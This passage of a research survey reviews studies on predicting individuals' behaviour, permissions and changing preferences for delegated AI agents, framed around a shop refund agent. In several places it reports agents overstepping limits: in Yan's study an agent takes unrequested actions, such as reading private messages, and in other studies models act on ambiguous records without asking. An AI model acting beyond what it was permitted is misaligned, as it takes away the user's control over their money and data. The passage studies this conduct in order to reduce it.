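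Without extra training, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, was right 11.86% of the time. Lu and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on other sessions, which raised its accuracy from 4.25% to 17.26%. Claude wrote a plausible reason for each action in the training data, because the log contained none. Training without these reasons gave 16.67%, so most of the gain came from the actions.

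Real shoppers searched nearly three times per session, often just to fix or extend their last search. One typed "disney gift" and then "disney gift card". The trained model predicted the second search correctly, while Claude clicked on a gift card in the results. Claude predicted the shopper's action incorrectly, but its click may have been just what she needed, and an agent shopping for her should probably do the same.

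The models without extra training also bought too much. Lu and colleagues suspect this is because developers usually train and test such models on completing tasks, while about 86% of the real sessions ended without a purchase. They scored the models' purchase predictions with F1, which combines the share of real purchases a model predicts with the share of its predicted purchases that are real. DeepSeek-R1 scored 20% and the trained Qwen model 34%. If the test sessions had the same share of purchases as the whole dataset, a program that always predicted a purchase would score about 24%.

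These results don't show how much a personal record helps, because the model's input was only the current session. Training fitted the model to how shoppers in general behave.

### What the shopper's own record added

*OPeRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also collected personal records. A browser extension recorded 51 people's Amazon shopping over four weeks and asked them at random moments why they had just done something. The shoppers also completed a survey about their background, personality and shopping habits, and some gave a 20-minute interview. The researchers then tested models on 90 sessions from 15 of these people.

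In *Customer-R1* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), an overlapping team trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same dataset, first to copy the recorded actions and then with rewards for correct predictions. Its accuracy rose from 7.32% to 39.58%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, repeated the original test with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Together, the three studies show how much the survey and interview profile helped:

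| Model | Accuracy without the profile | Accuracy with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 22.06% | 21.51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.09% | 17.06% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 10.20% | 7.32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 37.80% | 39.58% |

The profile made the untrained models slightly worse and improved the trained model's accuracy by less than two points. The trained model reached 37.80% with no profile, but only 28.94% with a different shopper's profile. Most of the gap of more than ten points between the right and wrong profiles therefore came from the harm done by the wrong one. If a shop had several managers, mixing up their records could be worse than keeping none.

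The study barely tested the shoppers' stated reasons. Removing them along with the profile lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy only to 21.28%, but the filtered dataset had just 207 reasons for 5,856 actions, so the model rarely had one to use. The trained model's accuracy fell more without reasons, from 37.80% to 34.15%, but Claude had made up most of those reasons after seeing what the shoppers did, so we can't conclude much about the value of asking people for their reasons.

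Chen and colleagues also built profiles from behaviour alone. For each recorded action, a model listed the other options on the page and inferred why the shopper had chosen as she did. It then combined these inferences into a description of her, which cost about $79 per person. With this profile, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 25.69% of the time. This could mean that behaviour is a better guide than self-description, or that some of the answers leaked into the profiles, since Chen and colleagues don't report keeping the test sessions out of them. They did hold back sessions for another test, which was to predict the kinds of product people would shop for next. A model using the inferred profile ranked the categories somewhat better than one reasoning from the raw log, but their F1 scores were the same.

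The best evidence that a personal record helps comes from a study of phone use. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) used a month of screenshots from 20 people. Models used a person's last 16 actions to predict the next eight, and another model scored from 0 to 1 how similar the prediction was to what the person did. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.26 with no further history and 0.27 when it could look up the person's past actions. A smaller model trained on the person's own first two weeks scored 0.38 in the fourth week.

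When Shaikh and colleagues trained the smaller model on ten other people instead, it averaged about 0.26 on five people outside that group. The test data seem to have differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the gain came from the person's own record. Most agents look up past decisions the way Gemini did. A refund agent that does this may leave much of the manager's record unused, but training it on her rulings would make it harder for her to inspect and correct what it had learned.

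Even the personally trained models were usually wrong. Only about 17% of their predictions scored 0.5 or more, where 0.5 roughly means that the actions were right but some details were wrong. Shaikh and colleagues also point out that someone who habitually procrastinates may not want a model that helps them procrastinate.

### Right totals, wrong people

After training, the model in Lu and colleagues' study searched, clicked and left in roughly the same proportions as real shoppers, but got more than four fifths of individual actions wrong. Errors about individuals can cancel out in the totals. Suppose ten coats are equally popular. A program that clicks on one at random will give each coat the right share of clicks, but it will match a particular shopper's choice only 10% of the time.

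Matching the totals can even make individual predictions worse, just as an agent that copies the manager's noise matches her less often than one that always gives her usual ruling. Lu and colleagues therefore think simulated shoppers may already be useful for finding problems with a website, but not for predicting what a particular person will do.

Newer simulators try to account for both the individual shopper and how shoppers behave in general. *ShopMind* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluates each possible action separately on whether it suits the particular shopper and whether real shoppers behave that way. In the paper's example, a discount attracts a bargain hunter but makes someone who cares about quality suspicious, so a model of the average customer would be wrong about both shoppers.

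Exact matching may also make the models look worse than they are. It gives no credit for a search that means the same thing in different words, and people make typos and idle clicks that they might not repeat. For survey-based twins, researchers could measure people's consistency by asking the same questions two weeks later. But a shopper can't repeat a session as if it were new, so we don't know how close 39.58% is to the highest achievable score.

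### When people say one thing and do another

An agent's record may also contain statements about what a person is going to do. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models weigh such statements against past behaviour. It used records of 42 people at a Chinese university, who each played a six-round game with each of five AI agents, for a total of 1,260 rounds. In each round, the person and the agent could talk before each chose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, they got 2 points each. If only one defected, the defector got 3 points and the other got nothing. If both defected, neither got anything.

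Eight open-weight models, which had not taken part in the games, then predicted each person's choices from the earlier decisions, the dialogue or both. Zhang and colleagues scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a model gave a higher chance of cooperation to a randomly chosen round in which someone cooperated than to one in which someone defected. Guessing scores 0.5, and separating the two kinds of round perfectly scores 1.

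Past decisions alone gave an AUC of 0.80, and dialogue alone gave 0.70. Adding dialogue to the decisions brought no detectable gain, with an AUC of 0.79. People's statements of what they would do were a particularly poor guide, with an AUC of 0.55, because people announced cooperation in 96% of them. They defected after more than a quarter of those announcements, and nearly half of all defections came straight after a promise to cooperate.

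Dialogue did change the predictions, but the gains and losses cancelled out. In the 646 rounds where people stated a decision, adding that round's dialogue to the current game's decisions had these effects on accuracy:

| Rounds with a stated decision | Decisions only | Decisions and dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Kept (470 rounds) | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Broken (176 rounds) | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| All | 0.73 | 0.74 |

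A program that treated every statement as true would score 1 on the kept statements, 0 on the broken ones and 0.73 overall. Once the models were given the dialogue, they came close to doing this.

People's statements were informative, but the models gave them too much weight. Sometimes people announced a choice they hadn't made before in that game, such as saying they would cooperate when they had only defected. From past decisions alone, the models predicted a 13% chance that people would keep their word. With the dialogue included, the prediction rose to 69%. People kept their word 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also inserted a sentence announcing a decision in rounds where people hadn't stated one. When it contradicted what the person went on to do, the share of correct predictions fell from 75% to 8%.

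Showing the models a person's earlier broken promises helped only a little, perhaps because the promises and the choices appeared in different parts of the record. Zhang and colleagues then listed what the person had said in each earlier round next to what they had then done. When people announced a new choice, the average predicted chance that they would cooperate fell from 69% to 40%, which matched how often they did. For people who had already broken their word in that game, it fell from 60% to 40%, still above the 29% of rounds in which they cooperated.

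The shop could keep the same kind of list for the manager. Suppose she announces every January that she will be strict about late claims, and by March she is paying them again. An agent forecasting the shop's refund bill should expect the same this year. But if she tells the agent to refuse late claims, it shouldn't pay them just because she probably would. She may have delegated the job because she gives in. As Zhang and colleagues note, a forecast of what someone will do is not authorization to do it, and someone who doesn't do what they said may just have changed their mind.

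### The same person with different counterparts

The five AI agents in the game had different personalities, and people cooperated with some more than others. In the rounds used to test the predictions, people cooperated 70.6% of the time with the agreeable agent and 54.5% with the extraverted one. Even when given all the earlier decisions and dialogue, the models predicted 64.5% and 63.1%. The average prediction across all five agents was almost exactly right because the models predicted too much cooperation with some agents and too little with others, and these errors cancelled out.

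People also cooperated somewhat more with agents whose main trait they shared, and the models largely missed this as well. Giving the models the person's personality scores removed only about a quarter of the error. The list of promises and choices may have worked better because it showed the relevant pattern directly, while the models had to infer from a personality score how the person would treat a particular agent.

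The manager's rulings may also depend on the customer. If she is patient with first-time buyers and strict with resellers, the shop would need to check the agent's accuracy for each group.

A game played for points is limited evidence about how an agent would handle refunds. The games were short, and cooperation fell from 82% in the first round to 42% in the last, after which the agent had no chance to retaliate. The eight models were fairly small and had their reasoning turned off, so stronger models might be harder to deceive. The result about announcements of a new choice is based on only 53 rounds from 20 people.

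The players also had a reason to mislead the agent, because a promise to cooperate could win them points. The manager gains nothing by misleading her own agent, so her statements should be more reliable than theirs, though she may still misjudge what she will do. The game more closely resembles the agent's dealings with customers. If a customer promises to send a coat back once the refund arrives, the agent should check whether they kept such a promise last time.

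## Using past permissions, and knowing when to ask

The manager told her agent not to refund gift cards without asking her. Suppose it asks about forty gift cards over two months, and she says yes every time. The agent can now predict her answer to the forty-first request almost perfectly, but it still doesn't have permission to skip the question, because she agreed only to those forty refunds and never withdrew the instruction. She may be checking each request for stolen cards, and that check is still useful after forty honest customers in a row.

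*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) mathematically separates what a user wants from what she has permitted. Her feedback changes the agent's estimate of what she wants, but it doesn't change what she has permitted. An agent that doesn't know whether it has permission may ask, but it may not act.

Permission can also cover decisions that the agent would not predict the manager to make. If she tells it to approve every claim under $20, it is allowed to pay a $15 claim that she would have refused herself on a bad day.

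### What agency law lets an agent infer

Courts have long had to decide what human agents may do without express permission. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed to him, that she wants him to act. This lets him fill gaps in her instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who asks an agent to send a document by overnight mail without naming a courier, which leaves the choice to the agent. But if she sets a limit of $100 and he spends $150, he may owe her the extra $50. Software can't owe money, so it lacks this reason to be careful.

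Past dealings can extend an agent's authority, but only to similar acts, and only if the principal knew about the earlier ones. In *Central Surety & Insurance Corporation v. O. & S. Wholesale Company, Inc* (1937), a case before the Arkansas Supreme Court, a local insurance agent named John Holman had told a company that its cover against theft by a new employee would start on the day it applied. The employee worked for a week and then disappeared with several hundred dollars and a car. Holman said he had been giving this kind of temporary cover for ten years. The court accepted that a principal who knowingly goes along with a series of acts indicates that the agent may do similar things in future. But the evidence showed that the insurer's general agent had known of only one such case, which happened later and involved a different insurer. Holman's written powers also did not include this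 kind of cover. *Brientnall v. Peters*, a 1934 case, likewise limits the inference to acts of the same kind.

If the manager reads a weekly list of the agent's small refunds on late claims and never objects, the agent has some reason to think it may continue. Her silence gives it no such reason if the refunds appear only in a log she never opens, however many there are. These rules were made for people, and courts may treat software differently, but the rules seem a sensible guide for designing an agent.

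### Predicting what people would permit

Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), tested how well a model can predict permissions. They asked 205 people in the US to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide which data it could share with which tools, such as passport details with a travel-booking service. Participants could allow or refuse each request permanently, or do so just once and have the assistant ask again next time.

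A language model then predicted each person's decisions on tasks it hadn't seen. It knew the person's demographics and attitudes to privacy, and it also received confident predictions from a second model, which looked at people with similar past decisions. Wu and colleagues varied how much of the person's own history it could use:

| Past tasks in the person's history | Accuracy | Share of refused requests that the model granted |
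|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 2–8 | 82.1% | 21.2% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

People allowed 69.3% of these requests, so a program that allowed everything would have been slightly more accurate than the model with no history. Giving the model one to four past tasks raised its accuracy by 10.8 points, and the rest of the history added another 7.4. People were fairly consistent within areas such as entertainment or health, which probably explains why a short record helped so much.

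The model reached 94.4% accuracy on the 25.9% of requests it was most confident about. The person would have to decide the rest.

Accuracy also varied widely between people, averaging 97.6% for the fifth whom the model predicted best and 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst. One person shared data freely for travel, health and smart-home tasks but usually refused for finance, shopping and social ones, and the model predicted that person's choices correctly only 49% of the time. The model was also much more accurate on harmless data than on sensitive data, with 100% accuracy for fitness goals and 59.1% for payment details. When it was wrong about payment details, it had usually refused a request that the person would have allowed.

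A bigger limitation for an agent is that Wu and colleagues trained and tested the model only on the "always" and "never" answers. On average, people chose "always" for about 34% of requests and "never" for about 11%. So for more than half of the requests, they wanted the assistant to ask again next time, whatever they had decided this time. The manager's gift cards are this kind of case, and the 85.1% doesn't measure whether a model can recognize such cases.

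Past permissions can also be mistakes. The researchers included some requests for data that the task didn't need. When people wrongly believed the data were necessary, they allowed more than three quarters of these requests. An agent that learned from those answers would overshare.

### When a stated preference misleads the model

Another approach is to ask people for their general preferences at the start. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025), 307 people in the US and UK wrote a short statement about how they felt about sharing personal information. They then made 14,682 decisions in total about whether smartphone apps could use things like their camera, contacts or location. Two language models decided on the same requests, with and without the statements.

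The statements raised GPT-4o's average agreement with people's decisions from 66.5% to 70.4%, and Mistral Medium 3's from 67.4% to 69.9%. But agreement rose by as much as 55 points for some people and fell by as much as 33 for others.

Groschupp and colleagues looked at the ten people whose statements most helped the model get their decisions right and the ten whose statements hurt most. The first group tended to have strong views and act on them. One wrote that they granted every permission an app requested, and then did so. In the second group, some people had written very permissive statements but refused many requests, or had written very restrictive ones but granted many. The model followed their statements and got their decisions wrong. Others had balanced views and made mixed decisions, so their statements gave the model little useful information.

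Past decisions may be a better guide than statements. History added 18 points in the other study, while statements added at most 4, and Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment gave a similar result. But the two permission studies are hard to compare because they used different models and requests, and only one dropped the answers in which people wanted the assistant to ask again. When Groschupp and colleagues gave GPT-4o eight of a person's decisions as well as the statement, agreement fell by about one point. The model granted fewer requests that the person had refused, but it also refused more that the person had allowed.

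Some of the disagreements may not have been the model's mistakes. The researchers showed people 611 decisions in which GPT-4o had allowed something they had refused, or refused something they had allowed, along with its reasons. People sided with the model 49% of the time. They sided with it in 60% of the cases where they had said "always allow" and it had refused, but in only 27% of those where they had refused and it had allowed. This might mean that the model was closer to what people would endorse on reflection, or that language models write persuasive explanations. Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't distinguish the two.

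They also tried letting the model decide only when it was confident, and required much more confidence to allow a request than to refuse one. It could then handle 64% of requests without granting anything the person had refused, but about 30% of its decisions refused something the person had allowed. This could be reasonable for phone permissions, because the person can usually change the setting later, but it would be bad for refunds, where a wrong refusal means that a customer with a broken zip doesn't get her money back.

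### Reasoning from precedent

An agent could instead act only when a particular past ruling settles the new case. Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, built a system called ARIEL that does this for data sharing. It describes each request by the type of data, whose data they are, who sends them, who receives them, and the purpose or conditions. It then works as follows:

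1. Before any new requests arrive, a language model ranks the possible values of these features for the person. For example, it ranks data from least to most sensitive and recipients from most to least trusted. It uses her past rulings where they are informative and general norms where they aren't.
2. When a request arrives, ARIEL finds the past requests that differ from it in no more than one feature.
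3. The language model places the two differing values in the ranking. A past approval settles the new request if the new one is no riskier. A past refusal settles it if the new one is at least as risky.
4. Each past ruling that settles the request gets one vote, and the majority wins. If no ruling settles it or the votes are tied, ARIEL asks the person.

Suppose a woman let her agent give a bank her full Social Security number to open an account. If the same bank asks for part of the number for the same purpose, her earlier approval covers the request, because part of the number is less sensitive than all of it. If she had approved only the partial number, the agent would have to ask her before giving the full one. ARIEL also wouldn't apply her approval to a tax official who asks for the number for her tax return, because the recipient and purpose are different.

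The same logic would work for refunds. Say the manager has ruled on a claim for $80, and a new claim is identical except for the amount:

| Her past ruling | New claim | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Approved $80 | $60 | Approves |
| Approved $80 | $120 | Asks her |
| Refused $80 | $120 | Refuses |
| Refused $80 | $60 | Asks her |

This logic works only if the ranking is right. For most managers, a smaller refund is probably always easier to approve than a larger one, but rankings of people and data are less certain. Flemings and colleagues point out that someone might consider her income more sensitive than her Social Security number when the recipient is a parent, and less sensitive when it is a friend. Precedents for single refunds also don't set a limit on the total. The $80 approval would justify a $60 refund, but if the same customer made twenty such claims in a month, the manager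 would surely want to know.

Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on two existing surveys, one about smart-home assistants and one about student records. For each of 802 people, it used 60 past judgments to decide ten new requests. The comparison was with a language model that saw the same 60 judgments and could also answer "undetermined". They scored the approvals with F1, the measure used for the shoppers' purchases. These are the results for GPT-5:

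| Survey | Plain model: F1 | Plain model: requests decided | ARIEL: F1 | ARIEL: requests decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart home | 80.0% | 4,921 of 5,000 | 87.4% | 3,810 of 5,000 |
| Student records | 74.4% | 2,961 of 3,020 | 84.8% | 1,603 of 3,020 |

On requests involving student records, ARIEL fell 15.2 points short of a perfect score, about 40% less than the plain model's 25.6. But ARIEL sent nearly half of those requests back to the person, compared with 2% for the plain model.

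Most of the improvement came from this selection. The plain model's F1 on student records was 74.0% when it had to answer every request. On only the requests that ARIEL could settle, it was 82.0%, close to ARIEL's 84.8%. The gap was larger with Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 78.7% against 84.1%. So ARIEL's main advantage over a plain model is identifying the requests that the record doesn't settle. It also shows which past rulings led to each decision.

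The researchers examined 20 of ARIEL's errors. Ten came from bad rankings, often because someone like a housemate had appeared only once or twice in the record. Five came from putting a value at the wrong level, and five from people contradicting their own earlier judgments. ARIEL could ask the person whenever her past rulings conflict, instead of taking a vote. Asking seems better for the refund agent, since a conflict may reflect favouritism that the manager would want to correct.

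The surveys asked people whether sharing certain data was acceptable, not whether an AI agent could share it for them. Flemings and colleagues cite evidence that people's preferences can change when they delegate the decision to an agent, so even a correct prediction of someone's survey answer might not amount to permission.

### DelegationBench and the decision to ask

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether models recognize when they need to ask. Each of its 156 short scenarios has an instruction, some background and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a picture to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is a reasonable way to do this, but permanently deleting it is harder to justify.

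These two versions form one of 48 matched pairs. Each pair is meant to vary only one of four features: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether the user can undo the action, or whether other people will see the result. Three computer science students labelled every scenario, and Pochampally compared ten models' answers with the students' majority view.

The models agreed with the students on 50.6% to 73.4% of scenarios. After looking at the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a keyword rule, which was to ask for information if the text contains certain phrases about missing facts, ask for permission if a risky word appears outside the instruction, and otherwise act. The rule agreed with the students on 69.1% of scenarios, more than eight of the ten models did.

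The rule did well because risky words tend to appear in scenarios where the students wanted the agent to ask. But it ignores what the words mean in each case, and its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs. The models changed how often they acted, in the expected direction, in 22 to 34 pairs. In one pair, the agent could move a meeting, which the user had told it to do in one scenario, while in the other the user had only asked it to look for conflicts. The rule ignores risky words in the instruction, so it has almost no way to distinguish the two scenarios.

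The students' labels also helped the rule. When the instruction no longer requested the action, every model became at least 78 percentage points less likely to act, but most students still said to act in 8 of the 12 such scenarios. A model would therefore lose points for refusing to do things nobody had requested. The students may have been predicting that the user would be happy with the result, while the models required something closer to actual permission. The models' approach seems safer for an agent with access to someone's money.

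The labels came from only three students, who often disagreed. A model's agreement could change by up to 25 points depending on which student was the reference, although the ranking of the models stayed much the same. The labels also record what the students considered reasonable, not what any particular principal would want.

### Asking less when acting

Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks that the models had to carry out with simulated tools. The models could still ask the user a question at any point, but every model asked less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgments but in only 4.2% of the tasks, and Gemini 3.6 Flash went from 40.0% to 6.7%.

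The experiment doesn't show why. When judging, a model sees the action and a list of responses that includes asking for permission, which may prompt it to consider whether it needs to ask. When carrying out a task, it has to come up with the action itself, and nothing mentions permission. It may also choose a safer action than the one in the original scenario, which would leave less to ask about. The models used the proposed tool in 60% to 84% of the tasks, so safer choices could explain some of the drop, but probably not all. A shop shouldn't assume that its agent will ask as often in practice as it does in a questionnaire.

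The models did much better with explicit rules. Pochampally gave three of them written policies that determined whether to act or ask. Their accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of case, ranged from 97.3% to 100%, and all six errors were unnecessary questions. This suggests that the manager should write "ask me before refunding a gift card" rather than rely on the agent to infer this from her past rulings. The rule would also have to remain in the agent's context after compaction.

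How an agent asks also affects whether it acts on the reply. When a model had asked a plain permission question, replying "yes, go ahead" led it to act in 117 of 120 cases. When it had asked whether to act now or later, the same reply worked only a third of the time, since "yes" doesn't answer that question.

Sometimes the agent needs a fact rather than permission. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations matched her name. If the search listed both, 36 older models went ahead in 20% of runs on average. If it showed one and only stated that there were two, they went ahead in 54%. The newest Claude and GPT models never went ahead in either case. But when the search returned one reservation with no sign of the other, even they acted in at least 93% of runs. Better models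 can't fix this, because they can't see any reason to ask. The shop has to make sure a search for a customer shows everyone with that name.

### Wrong actions and interruptions

Asking more often prevents mistakes but takes up the person's time. The permission-prediction study gives a rough idea of how many questions it takes to prevent one mistake. If its model decided 1,000 requests by itself, it would get about 149 wrong. If it decided only the 259 it was most confident about, it would get about 15 wrong and leave 741 to the person, who would answer five or six questions for each mistake avoided. Asking that often would be excessive for $5 refunds but reasonable for $400 jackets, so the agent should need more confidence to act when more is at stake.

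This calculation assumes that people answer carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. For another, a model decided which actions needed approval. The last group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private information.

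| Who decided when to ask | Questions per person | Actions beyond the task that were blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the agent always asked | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person, through rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who set their own rules answered fewer questions than those who had to approve every action, but they also blocked fewer unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then usually said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when asked. It isn't clear why they approved so many more than the other groups.

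Not all of these approvals were mistakes. One unrequested action was a call to the airport to confirm the flight. All 31 people in the rules group who were asked about it agreed, and they may have been glad of the suggestion. But 17 of 23 also let the agent read their private messages, which the task didn't require. Approval gives the agent permission, but it doesn't prove that the person thought about the question for long.

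Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared about whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened. This suggests that instead of asking first, an agent could act and tell the person while she can still reverse the decision. The refund agent could approve a claim, notify the manager and wait a day before sending the money. The shop's software should send the notice automatically rather than leave it to the agent. When Zhao and colleagues let 13 older models take actions that the user could undo, 12 acted despite a sign of a second matching record, and 11 of those 12 mentioned the problem to the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

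## Experiments on preferences that change

The manager's answers can go out of date after the agent stores them. She might change her mind about refunding shoes that a customer has worn outdoors. A ruling may also have made sense only temporarily. For example, if she accepted claims up to sixty days after delivery during a courier strike in December, an agent that learned from those rulings without knowing about the strike would still accept such claims in June.

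Events can also cancel an instruction that she never withdraws. If she told the agent to send local customers to the Leeds branch with their returns, and the branch then closes, no later entry in the record contradicts the instruction. In each case the agent has a stale preference, meaning a stored preference that the person no longer holds. (A preference can also be current and still not belong in the case at hand, which is a separate problem.)

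### Life events that change a preference

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice changes in preference that a person never announces. In its main example, a woman who likes Socratic philosophical discussion becomes a chief executive and begins to prefer direct advice. She tells her assistant about the job but not about the new preference.

They generated such cases with a program that tracks each simulated user's preferences and the links between them, such as between diet and choice of restaurant. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences. When it does, the program picks two to five linked preferences, and a language model invents an event that could plausibly change all of them, along with the new preferences. The model then writes a conversation that mentions only the event. Later conversations follow the new preferences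 and sometimes reveal them.

This produced 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 users, with six months of conversations for each user. A model reads the conversations and picks the reply that best suits the user now. If the user's preference has changed, one of the four wrong replies usually suits the old preference.

The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time, and ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. These scores are low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had all answered wrongly without seeing the conversations, so the right reply tends to look unattractive. Average accuracy was 25.1% on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones, which suggests that most of the difficulty had little to do with preferences changing.

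When the models were wrong, they chose the earlier preference 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if they had spread their errors evenly. All 25 models were above 25%. But three language models had written the conversations, and the rate was 38.2% for conversations by o3 and close to 25% for the other two. The average is therefore weak evidence that models in general tend to choose earlier preferences.

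A smaller test with newer models is more convincing. It used 200 questions about changed preferences and varied what the model could read:

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| All six months | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

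When given only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra made 146 mistakes and chose the earlier preference in 76 of them. Gemini 4 Argon made 84 mistakes and chose the earlier preference in 47. The models had the evidence but often didn't work out what it implied. Adding one sentence helped a lot, so the manager should write "the Leeds branch has closed, so stop sending returns there" rather than just mention the closure.

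Searching the record didn't help either. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, while picking the same number of messages at random would have found it for 22.1%. A conversation about a promotion, for example, may share no words with a question about how someone likes to receive advice. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to rely on this search, its accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2%.

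### Interests that expire

In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built 200 simulated users from over a million real social media actions, such as liking, saving or skipping a post. They tracked the users' interests over 30 days and found 1,554 sustained patterns. In 77% of them, the user kept returning to the same interest. Interest faded in 13%, grew into a new focus in 8%, and flared up briefly in 1%.

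An agent that assumed nothing ever changes would do well on most of these interests, so a good average score could hide complete failure on the rest. Jiang and colleagues therefore asked some questions after a short-term interest had expired, such as planning a cruise or shipping a car. The best system was GPT-5.5 using notes that it had written and repeatedly revised itself. It scored 79.9%, but still relied on the outdated preference 25.7% of the time. (The figures add up to more than 100%, presumably because the score also gives credit for other qualities of an answer.)

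GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% with the full history and 56.9% with Mem0, a commercial memory system that stores short dated facts and retrieves those closest to the question. With Mem0, it used the outdated preference 51.4% of the time. A note about a cruise still closely matches a question about holidays after the cruise is over, and the model evidently used such notes despite their dates. Coding agents that searched the history themselves used the outdated preference 37% to 40% of the time.

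A model's own notes worked best here but worst in HorizonBench, probably because the tasks differ. A model that revises its notes can delete a cruise from them once it is over, but it may also delete a remark about a new job that later turns out to matter. The notes lose other details too. When users wanted to find a post they only vaguely remembered, GPT-5.5 scored 6.2% with its notes and 48.8% with the full history.

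### One person's tastes in two kinds of memory

In *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents had to order food, choose local services and book travel for 56 simulated users whose preferences changed over time. The researchers wrote the preferences by hand. The average user gained 36 preferences, dropped between seven and eight, and modified about five. Some changes never show up directly in what the user says or buys. For example, a user may want lighter meals only while ill, or drop the preferences they had during a pregnancy once it ends.

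Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 50.3% of tasks with the full history. It completed 45.4% with a memory that it rewrote after each new batch of records, and 43.0% with one that retrieved pieces of the raw record. Even when the researchers gave the agents the correct current preferences, the Claude models completed only 51.2% of tasks on average, so stale or missing memories weren't the only problem.

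One simulated user, a 26-year-old woman in Jinzhou, China, shows how the two kinds of memory can diverge. She switches from spicy food to light Cantonese dishes in March, says in the summer that she loves durian, and later stops eating pork. In September she asks for a bowl of tong sui, a sweet Cantonese soup, without mentioning durian or her preference for delivery from shops rated at least 4.3. Two shops, rated 5.0 and 4.0, sell a durian tong sui under the same name.

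The rewritten memory listed both the durian and the rating limit, and the agent ordered from the shop rated 5.0. The retrieval memory also reflected her new taste, because it found past conversations about durian that resembled the request. But it missed the rating limit, a standing rule unrelated to soup, and the agent ordered from the shop rated 4.0 without looking up its rating.

This is one order by one invented person, so it doesn't settle which memory is better. Across all the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on all four attempts slightly more often with retrieval (29.9%) than with the rewritten memory (25.9%).

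### When memory is worse than none

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a lesson that used to be right becomes wrong. A scripted agent chose a tool for each of 160 consecutive tasks. A hidden rule determined which tool would work, and the rule reversed partway through. During the reversal, an agent whose memory kept every entry in use succeeded 21% of the time, because the memory still recommended a tool that had stopped working. An agent with no memory succeeded 31% of the time.

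A memory that overwrote old entries also scored 21%. It replaced an entry only after the agent had succeeded with a different tool, and an agent that keeps following the old entry rarely tries another tool. A refund agent could get stuck in the same way if it never offers exchanges because the manager once disliked them, since it would then never see her approve one.

Zhou and colleagues instead retire an entry when enough evidence goes against it. Their method works as follows:

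1. The system files each entry under a key that identifies its subject, such as "late claims", along with what the entry recommends.
2. When new evidence arrives under the same key, the system counts whether it supports the entry or contradicts it.
3. It estimates the entry's reliability as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), where s is the number of supporting observations and f the number of contradicting ones. It retires the entry if this falls below 0.3 after at least five observations.
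4. It also retires an entry that has been right in no more than about a third of recent cases, once there are at least three.
5. Retired entries go into an archive. The agent no longer acts on them, but people can inspect them, and new evidence can bring an old recommendation back.

The fourth step matters for well-established habits. An entry with 20 supporting observations would need 49 contradictions before the third step retired it.

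With this method, the agent succeeded 95% of the time during the reversal. Most of its mistakes came just after the rule changed, before it had seen enough evidence. The results were less impressive in a separate test where users' preferences changed:

| Memory | Tool choices during the reversal | Preferences during the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every entry in use | 21% | 14% |
| None | 31% | 84% |
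| Retires contradicted entries | 95% | 87% |

Over the whole preference test, retiring entries did no better than having no memory at all. The user's recent feedback already determined the right answer, so an old profile could mostly only get in the way. The method prevented the damage, but this test doesn't show that the memory was worth having. (For preferences, the researchers used a version that also tries out new entries before relying on them.)

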